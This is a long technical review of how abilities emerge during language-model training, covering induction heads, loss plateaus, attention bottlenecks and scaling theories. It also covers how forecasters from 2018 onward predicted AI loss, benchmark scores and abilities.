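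An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 Transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to see when these heads form. They also measured how much each model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th.

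Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than earlier in the text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4, or a perplexity a third lower, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same stretch, except in ordinary one-layer models, which never formed them and never gained much from context.

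The change was large enough to appear as a bump in the training loss, a short period when the loss fell faster than before or after. This is unusual, because learning a single ability such as arithmetic barely affects the average loss. Predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect if the models had begun copying from earlier text. They became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

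Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it. They removed this need by mixing each key with the key of the previous token:

k′ⱼ = m kⱼ + (1 − m) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of m, between 0 and 1. With mixed keys, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. The researchers then switched off one head at a time in small models. In models with only attention layers, almost all the gain from context came from induction heads. The result is harder to interpret in small models that also have feed-forward networks, because removing a head also changes what those networks do with its output.

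*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar sudden fall in loss in small Transformers that had to copy the right label from their prompt. Early in training, the first-layer heads lowered the loss directly. By the end, cutting their direct path to the output reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

### Progress while the loss is flat

In abrupt learning, the training loss stays almost flat for a long time and then falls suddenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied this in a Transformer with one layer and one attention head. The model received 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after dividing each sum by 17. For an input that begins 5, 14, 9, the answer begins 5, 2, 6, because 5 + 14 = 19 leaves 2 and 14 + 9 = 23 leaves 6.

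For this task the right attention pattern is obvious, so Gopalani and Hu could measure how much of it the model had learned:

progress = (sum of |A| over the right pairs of tokens) ÷ (sum of |A| over all pairs)

where A is the attention weight from one token to another. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. The arithmetic probably explains part of the delay. Knowing only one of two numbers gives almost no information about the remainder of their sum, so attending to half of the right tokens hardly helps.

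During the plateau, the model had learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number, but otherwise tended to repeat itself. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the output that followed.

To test whether attention was slowing learning, the researchers multiplied the weights on the right tokens by 10 from the start of training, and the model learned the task sooner. When they multiplied the weights by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer. They also gave a new model the already trained attention and token vectors and trained only the rest, and the plateau disappeared. Giving it the trained feed-forward network instead of these made little difference.

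Gopalani and Hu used attention without the softmax to rule it out as the cause of the plateau. The softmax may still affect how suddenly an attention pattern forms. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of how the first-layer part of an induction head forms. It predicts that the pattern jumps from one state to another, like water freezing, if attention uses a softmax, but develops smoothly after an initial transition if it doesn't. The smooth development fits Gopalani and Hu's model, in which attention changed gradually but the loss fell abruptly, so a sudden fall in loss doesn't require a sudden change in attention.

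### Abilities in the Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same bottleneck in real language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models published with checkpoints from the whole of training. They chose five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten random seeds for each size. The models faced four tasks:

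| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Give the last number when a string of numbers appears a second time |
| Repetition | Complete a word that occurred earlier, such as "atten-" with "tion" |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list |
| Finding the recipient | Answer "Mary" after a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" |

An ability counted as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability. On the copying task, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but some smaller ones never did. The timing of success varied widely, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. Zhao and colleagues had found that the seed can determine whether a finished model has an ability. The Pythia results show that the seed also affects when the ability appears.

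*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plainer account of the experiment, describes one 410-million-parameter model. The probability it assigned to the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 60% within a short interval. All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. But a graph of probability can hide early progress. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on it, yet lowers the loss on that token by 4.6, more than the later rise from 1% to 60% does. The saved checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change that looks sudden could have taken that long.

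The researchers then tried to produce the ability early. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that could solve it and recorded where each head attended. They inserted these attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, which kept all its own parameters, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. Inserting the patterns from the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the gain, and using fewer heads recovered less. On the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the number to be copied. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head had attended mainly to "John" and switched to "Mary".

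This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already use the information and failed only because it attended to the wrong place. The evidence is limited, because each test used a single prompt and the researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on that same prompt. Different strings of numbers also became solvable at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found that the most helpful heads for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so the models had learned something more general than one string.

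Better attention alone doesn't always produce an ability. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT to fill in missing numbers in a table whose rows and columns followed a simple hidden structure. For about 15,000 steps the model copied the visible numbers and put zeros in the gaps, then it suddenly began to calculate the missing ones. When the researchers moved the attention parameters from the end of training into a checkpoint from step 4,000, the error on the missing numbers stayed at 0.22. The rest of the early network had probably not learned to work with parameters trained for 46,000 more steps. The Pythia experiment, by contrast, used two neighbouring checkpoints.

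### Which attention patterns are hard to learn?

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks in which they could set it. In the linear map task, the model reads a row of S bits and must output another row of the same length. Each output bit shows whether the number of ones among s particular input bits is odd or even, and the model has to discover which s bits matter for each output. With 16 bits and s = 3, the total loss fell in steps, with the model learning one output bit in each. In one step the researchers examined, two heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to attending to the right bits.

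The number of possible patterns for one output is the number of ways to choose s bits from S:

| Row length S | Bits that matter, s | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 |
| 16 | 3 | 560 |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million |

The models learned every version with 8 bits. With 16 bits, they had the most trouble when about half of the bits mattered, which is also where the number of possible patterns is highest. This suggests that training works like a search, but the number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. With 32 bits, the models almost always failed unless just one bit mattered or all of them did, even though there are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right bits, the model learned a task with 16 bits, 8 of which mattered, in under 1,000 steps. Without that help, it had made almost no progress after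 10,000.

Their other task kept the pattern simple and lengthened the text. The model had to predict how a row of coloured cells changes when each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With longer rows the loss stayed flat for longer, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Part of the difficulty may come from the training setup, because every batch had the same number of tokens and so contained fewer examples when the rows were longer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports that, in a minimal version of the copying task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take four times as long.

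If training searches for patterns, extra heads should help because each can search separately. Adding heads did lower the final loss on both tasks. A model with 128 heads, each working with a single number, could solve the linear map task. It learned the cell task much more slowly than a model with fewer, larger heads, probably because a head needs room to store the rule it has inferred. Large language models usually have more heads than small ones, which would help explain why they acquire abilities earlier and more reliably.

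Models with 8 or 12 layers failed on the linear map task, even though a single layer could solve it. Extra layers did help with the cells.

On the linear map task, where the same positions always matter, MLP-Mixer learned about ten times as fast as the Transformer. MLP-Mixer combines positions using fixed, learned weights instead of attention. It did worse on the cell task, probably because it had to learn the three-cell window separately at each position. Mamba and several other recurrent designs did worse than the Transformer on both tasks. If that carries over to text, attention has an advantage in acquiring some abilities, and a comparison of losses could miss it.

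### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Loss falls smoothly with scale, which seems hard to square with abilities that arrive all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how both can be true. They assume that a network learns separate skills or facts, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

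pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The number α sets how quickly skills become rarer, and dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the loss on a token is b before the network has the skill it needs and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills has an average loss of

L(n) = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

When n is large, an integral gives nearly the same result as the remaining sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so

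L(n) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (αζ(α+1))] × n^−α

The excess loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned, n. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the excess falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number it can learn from D tokens of text grows roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

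For example, let α = 1, a = 1 and b = 5. The second skill is then a quarter as common as the first, and the third is a ninth as common as the first.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.231 | 0.0201 |
| 20 | 1.119 | 0.0055 |
| 40 | 1.060 | 0.0014 |
| 80 | 1.030 | 0.0004 |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the excess over 1 roughly halves. Learning the 41st skill raises the probability of the right token from 0.7% to 37% on the few tokens that need that skill. The average loss falls by only 0.0014, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

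Michaud and colleagues built a data set that satisfies these assumptions, with 500 odd-or-even problems, some much more common than others. They trained simple networks without attention on it. The loss on each problem fell suddenly, at a different time for each, and the average loss followed a power law.

The evidence from language is much weaker. Across about 10 million tokens of text, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly between one Pythia model size and the next, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, but the theory is then hard to distinguish from ordinary gradual learning. Because there was only one model of each size, some of the sudden falls could also have been due to chance.

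The researchers also tried to measure how common different skills are, by grouping tokens that would change a small Pythia model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers, an ability that also appeared abruptly in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. Group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08 based on the models' losses. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the figures are compatible. But the test is lenient, because the two exponents imply values for α of 0.24 and 0.08. Doubling a model's size would lower the excess loss by 15% with the first value and by under 6% with the second.

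### Facts that connect

In the quantization model, when a network learns a skill depends only on how often the skill is useful. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) study a case where separate facts become more useful once enough of them connect. They trained a small GPT-style model on an artificial language with 900 things and people and 18,000 properties, divided into 10 classes. Each thing or person could have only properties from its own class, so a telephone, for example, could not walk.

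The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together. Soon afterwards it also improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. Lubana and colleagues think emergence typically happens this way, with a network learning a general rule and several tasks that depend on it improving together.

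The model took longer to learn which descriptions suit which things. At first it seemed to rely on pairs it had seen. Later its accuracy climbed faster and reached 30–35%. Memorised pairs could have accounted for at most 20%, so the model must have been generalising.

The researchers explain this change with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join up as one adds links between points. Suppose the training text mentions a tall man, a tall lawyer and a stoic lawyer, but never a stoic man. "Man" and "stoic" are still linked through "tall" and "lawyer". With few links there are many small clusters. Once the number of links passes about

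√(number of things × number of properties)

one large cluster begins to form, and the model can infer most of the missing pairs. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 400 links.

The theory predicts how the turning point moves as the number of properties grows, but not the training step at which it occurs. Four times as many properties should make it occur twice as late, and the accuracy of the model's descriptions roughly followed this rule. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences was delayed more, in proportion to the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many would make it appear eight times as late. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this difference. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real skills may depend on one another, which their formula ignores.

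### Abrupt learning and grokking

In 2022, an OpenAI group trained Transformers on tables of modular arithmetic and used the term "grokking" for the models' delayed success on unseen sums. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), this success came many passes through the same examples after the training loss had fallen almost to zero, and it depended on the variety of the data and on weight decay, a rule that keeps parameters small.

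In abrupt learning, the training loss itself plateaus. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new examples at every step from about 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so their model had no fixed set of answers to memorise, and its training and test losses were nearly the same. Watching only the training loss would reveal abrupt learning as it happened, but not grokking.

The formation of induction heads is abrupt learning, since Olsson and colleagues' models never saw the same training text twice. Lubana and colleagues' model is closer to a mixture of abrupt learning and grokking, because it moved from memorised pairs to a general rule, as in grokking, while receiving new sentences at every step.

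### From small models to large ones

The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters. Every full-scale model they followed showed the sudden gain from context and the new induction heads, but the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for each, and they did not test what happens when one removes the heads. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
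|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, from interventions | Strong, from interventions | Medium, mostly from correlation |
| They account for most of it | Strong, from interventions | Medium, from interventions | Medium, from correlation |

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One head that passed the test for induction heads on random tokens also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. These examples make it plausible that induction heads support more general in-context learning, but they can't show how much of that learning depends on them.

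Induction heads also don't fully explain how GPT-3 used worked examples. After the sudden change, predictions improved about as much between the 50th and 500th tokens in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models were better mainly because they gained more from the first few tokens. Yet Brown and colleagues found that worked examples helped GPT-3 and could hurt a small model. Induction heads may be necessary for learning from examples, but a small model can have them without being able to use examples as GPT-3 did.

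*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) confirms the early timing in three smaller, open models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training in all three. But the heads that did the copying early on overlapped with the final ones by only about a third, because some stopped copying and others started later. An ability can therefore persist while the parts of the network that produce it change. In one of the models, Xu also found a large change in attention long after copying had appeared. The share of heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, though these were almost 150 billion tokens apart.

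There is less evidence for the attention bottleneck in larger models. Gopalani and Hu examined Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo-2, which has 7 billion. Early in training, these models' internal vectors for different tokens were nearly identical, as in the small network during its plateau. In OLMo-2, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. However, the researchers did not change the attention in these models to test whether it was the cause. Baherwani and colleagues changed attention only in models with up to 410 million parameters and on elementary tasks, and they leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models arise in the same way.

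## Did anyone predict the gains of 2018 to 2022?

Forecasters predicted language models' loss well and their benchmark scores with mixed success. Hardly anyone wrote down in advance which abilities would appear, or when.

### Loss

OpenAI has the best claim to have predicted GPT-3's loss. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-3's loss was close to the curve they had predicted.

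In "The Scaling Hypothesis", Gwern describes the belief behind the project. It held that once researchers had a design that scales, they could simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour would follow because it was the easiest way to do well on varied data. He writes that DeepMind expected to invent the components of intelligence one by one, and that Google Brain was too practical for such an expensive gamble. OpenAI, which had less money than DeepMind, bet on scale.

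The argument for the belief starts from how well a program predicts text. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss, or prediction error, of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning words and spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. Always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, so the gap between a good model and a person must consist of a great many small improvements like this, including ones that require logic and an understanding of cause and effect. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have had to learn them.

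Gwern had never found this convincing, because it gives no estimate of how much text or how large a model would be needed. Enough text might not exist, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He also admits that GPT-3 surprised him. He had read the scaling papers, but thought the results of other large models, such as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, showed the curves beginning to bend. He expected that by about 100 billion parameters, further scaling would be hard to justify.

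After GPT-3, he projected the loss of a successor from the curve in Brown and colleagues' paper:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 gives a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much gives 1.24, which is 28% lower. Gwern thought this modest beside the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he believed had halved the loss. But he had calculated GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's with natural logarithms. In the same unit, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter. The projected step was therefore slightly larger than the one that had just surprised everybody. He didn't know what abilities it would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

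Crowds have forecast perplexity too. In a 2021 question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 41 people together predicted a record perplexity of 21.4 on the One Billion Word Benchmark for January 2022. The result was 20.25. For WikiText-103, another benchmark, 26 people on Metaculus predicted 15.5 for February 2023, and the result was 14.8. Both forecasts were too cautious, though only by about 0.05 in loss. But the first forecast missed most of the improvement since 2019, when the record was already 21.8. The crowd expected a drop of 0.4 from that record, and the actual drop was about 1.5.

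### Benchmark scores

To say how well a future model will do at a task, a forecaster has to translate loss into scores. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried this with the results that Brown and colleagues had published for eight sizes of model. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently much for the small ones, so he plotted scores against loss instead of size. He then fitted S-shaped curves, which one can write as

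score = 1/(1 + (L/L₅₀)^k)

where L is the loss, L₅₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and the best result, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words, however, stayed flat and then rose sharply, while scores on a set of questions written to fool language models had barely begun to improve even with GPT-3. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. From the curves, he estimated that near-perfect scores in every category would take at least 1,000 times as much compute. He thought 100,000 to a million times as much would more likely than not be enough.

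Google's PaLM, about three times the size of GPT-3, gave him a test in April 2022. In Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), the average score lands on the curve he had fitted to GPT-3:

| Compared with the 2020 curves | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests |
| On the curve | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below | Completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, answering factual questions |

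He didn't rely much on the average, since he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he had to infer it from the model's size and training data. Google had spent two years able to improve its methods, so a model that only matched the old curve was arguably a little disappointing. When he added GPT-4 in 2023, its average was again on trend, but OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than 20 tests.

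Finnveden's curves predict a score for a given loss, but not when a model will reach that loss. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, wanted forecasts with dates, and in August 2021 he commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. It had 60 to 70 participants and a $5,000 prize pool for each of four tests. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At the time, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

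| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The timing makes the miss on MATH look larger. Google published the result of its Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due. One day earlier the record was around 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they had predicted 52% for 2025, and Minerva almost reached that three years early.

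The prizes were small, and the website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Steinhardt had also paid a specialist forecasting group about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The 50.3% score on MATH was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected less progress than the crowd did, and found its forecasts for MATH surprisingly high.

Extrapolating from model size would not have helped forecasters much. In their 2023 review of these forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper quote "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" as saying that accuracy was rising very slowly with size and that real progress would need better methods. Google found such methods for Minerva, which it trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. It also had the model write out its reasoning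 and took the most common of many answers.

Some forecasters improved after this. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, checked predictions he had made in July 2022 for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his range, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again guessed too low on MMLU, with a central forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models should already give about 74%. Steinhardt himself had forgotten that developers would train later models on more data as well as making them larger.

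A bigger tournament, also from 2022, drew on 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting world events. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the experts had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend.

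Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, though. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, cited in a review of Metaculus forecasts on Open Philanthropy's website, found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates were about progress in language and mathematics from 2022 onwards.

### Kinds of ability

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning experts when AI would reach each of a long list of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, their forecasts were reasonable overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts thought AI would take years to write a high school history essay, or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. ChatGPT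 and GPT-4 did both within months.

These were abilities that somebody had thought to ask about. Nobody had charted GPT-3's most important new ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. The nearest thing to a forecast came from OpenAI in 2019, when Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks that appear in ordinary text, but they gave no size or date. Gwern wrote in his essay that he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen where it did.

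The question came up again in November 2021, in an online debate about how suddenly AI would advance, mainly between Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, posted a chart of Penn Treebank records. He wrote that GPT-3 broke from the trend, but that ordinary progress would have reached the same perplexity in another year or two. He suggested that perhaps OpenAI had seen a chance to spend heavily on computing power before anyone else did.

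Gwern replied that GPT-3's perplexity had nothing to do with its impact, and that nothing on the perplexity scale marks the point where a toy becomes useful. Someone forecasting from such a chart, he argued, can predict the next perplexity values but not the perplexity at which a model will start to learn from examples, solve a particular reasoning test, or support a business worth billions. He then asked whether anyone had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 would be able to do at 1.5 billion parameters, or that a larger model would learn from examples, and Barnett could not name anyone.

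Barnett reasonably found it a little suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were all easy to measure and those that jumped were not. When Google had people rate how sensible and specific its chatbots' replies were, the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Barnett also pointed out that nobody who believed in extrapolating trends had declared GPT-3's abilities impossible, so GPT-3 was hardly evidence against their view.

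*Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), published a few weeks before the debate, extends the trend in how well models predict text and finds that they would match estimates of human performance within a decade. It warns that this is only a linear regression and gives reasons to doubt it. Even if the date is right, the trend doesn't show what models will be able to do before then.

Christiano thought GPT-3 fitted his view, that AI improves along trends that can be extrapolated, much better than it fitted Yudkowsky's. In his view, GPT-3 showed that the trends had continued, when pessimists had expected on weak grounds that they would break. He said that researchers extrapolate scores on useful tasks as well as perplexity, and he was willing to predict benchmark scores and revenue. But being willing to extrapolate does not show that anyone had done so. Some useful scores, such as GPT-3's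 on arithmetic, also do not follow a line that one could have drawn in advance. Seven months after the debate, Minerva scored far higher on MATH than paid forecasters had extrapolated.

Yudkowsky held that the events people care about are thresholds, and that people can't tell from a smooth curve where those thresholds lie. Someone who had watched the same history on other planets could locate them on the curve, but we have only one history to observe. But someone who expects jumps without saying which ones, or when, hasn't predicted anything either. Barnett challenged Yudkowsky to pick a measurable ability, forecast a jump in it and bet on the forecast. Yudkowsky conceded that choosing the right milestone beforehand is much harder than recognising it afterwards.

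Gwern made the stronger argument about abilities. Barnett may well have been right that GPT-3 was only a year or two early, but he was talking about perplexity, and what surprised people was what the model could do. Memories of the period are weak evidence. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that researchers first dismissed the GPT-3 paper as disappointing, and within half a year were saying they had predicted it all along.

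### How often other technologies jump

One can also ask how often any technology leaps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures a leap, or discontinuity, in years:

discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ usual progress per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years a new record is ahead of the earlier trend. If a record that had been rising by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of more than 10 years and calls those of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

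By this measure, GPT-3 was not a discontinuity on the Penn Treebank. The loss had been falling by about 0.14 a year, and GPT-3, which came a year and a quarter after GPT-2, lowered it by 0.56. That is 4 years of progress at the earlier rate, so GPT-3 was a little under 3 years early. The trend from the best blend of models in 2011 to GPT-2 is slower, at about 0.11 a year, and by that trend GPT-3 was about 4 years early. But the measure doesn't suit language models well. At 0.14 a year, GPT-2's loss would have reached zero in about 26 years, so no model could have been 100 years ahead, however capable it was.

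AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, caused these discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts their average rate at about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 0.5% chance of such a discontinuity in the five years from 2018 to 2022.

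Even this is probably too high as a base rate. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. Two of the trends concerned AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and image recognition. Neither had a discontinuity of even 10 years. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that made the field famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

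The individual cases are more useful than the average. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but this gradual progress did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could cover the distance without stopping and did so about four times as fast as the best ships. Grace thinks people could have foreseen the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles by watching rockets gain speed faster than aeroplanes did.

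Language models may have crossed thresholds in much the same way, though unlike the width of the Atlantic in 1910, their thresholds were unknown. OpenAI could have plotted the curve for loss soon after 2018, but nobody knew how low the loss had to be before a model could learn from its prompt.

Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue rather than stall until the old trend catches up.

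### Dates

The timing of GPT-3 depended on when somebody would pay for it. Gwern estimated that training cost about $5 million, and thought that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people for such a model but lacked the conviction. In 1998 Moravec had predicted roughly when enough computing power would become cheap, but nobody could tell from a hardware forecast which company would use that power for a language model, or in which year.

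Spending has remained hard to predict. According to Planned Obsolescence, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. xAI has since trained Grok 4 with about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the price of compute would have had to fall by a factor of more than 40 for Grok 4 to stay within that range.

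Public reactions are even harder to predict. Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in mid-2022, that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared that November, and its success pushed them to do so. He later marked this as his most important wrong prediction, and believes that nobody at OpenAI expected the response either. He was better at predicting the direction of technical progress, guessing that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement.

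More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions that Cotra made in mid-January 2026. She had estimated the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March her figure already looked clearly too low. She later thought that AI had also disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found that case more ambiguous when she looked more closely.

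## Can the abilities of a larger model be forecast from smaller ones?

The forecasters of 2020 and 2021 had to work from published results. A developer can do better by training small versions of a planned model and extrapolating from them. Developers usually predict the large model's loss from its training compute, then use that loss to predict its score on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that developers predict loss first because early attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or compute gave noisy results. Models with the same loss, by contrast, tend to get similar scores whatever their size, as Du and colleagues also found.

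### How a small error in loss grows

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained models with 10²¹ to 10²² operations and wants a forecast for 10²⁴. If x is the compute in units of 10²² operations, two curves fit the small models' losses about equally well:

Curve A: L = 1.8 + 0.4 × x^(−0.15)

Curve B: L = 1.9 + 0.3 × x^(−0.19)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B |
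|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.365 | 2.365 |
| 10²² | 2.200 | 2.200 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.000 | 2.025 |

Over the range of the small models, the curves differ by at most about 0.002. Changing only the random seed of a training run can shift the result by ten times as much, so the developer has no good way to choose between them.

For the second step, developers commonly use an S-shaped logistic curve, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. For a test with four options per question, one can write it as

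score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ sets the halfway point and k the steepness, as in Finnveden's curves. With L₀ = 2.00 and k = 40, curve A gives a score of about 62% and curve B about 45%. A difference of about 1% in the loss has become 17 points on the test. The damage depends on where the model lands. Near the midpoint, every 0.01 of loss is worth about 7.5 points, but on an easier test with L₀ = 2.15, both curves give more than 99%.

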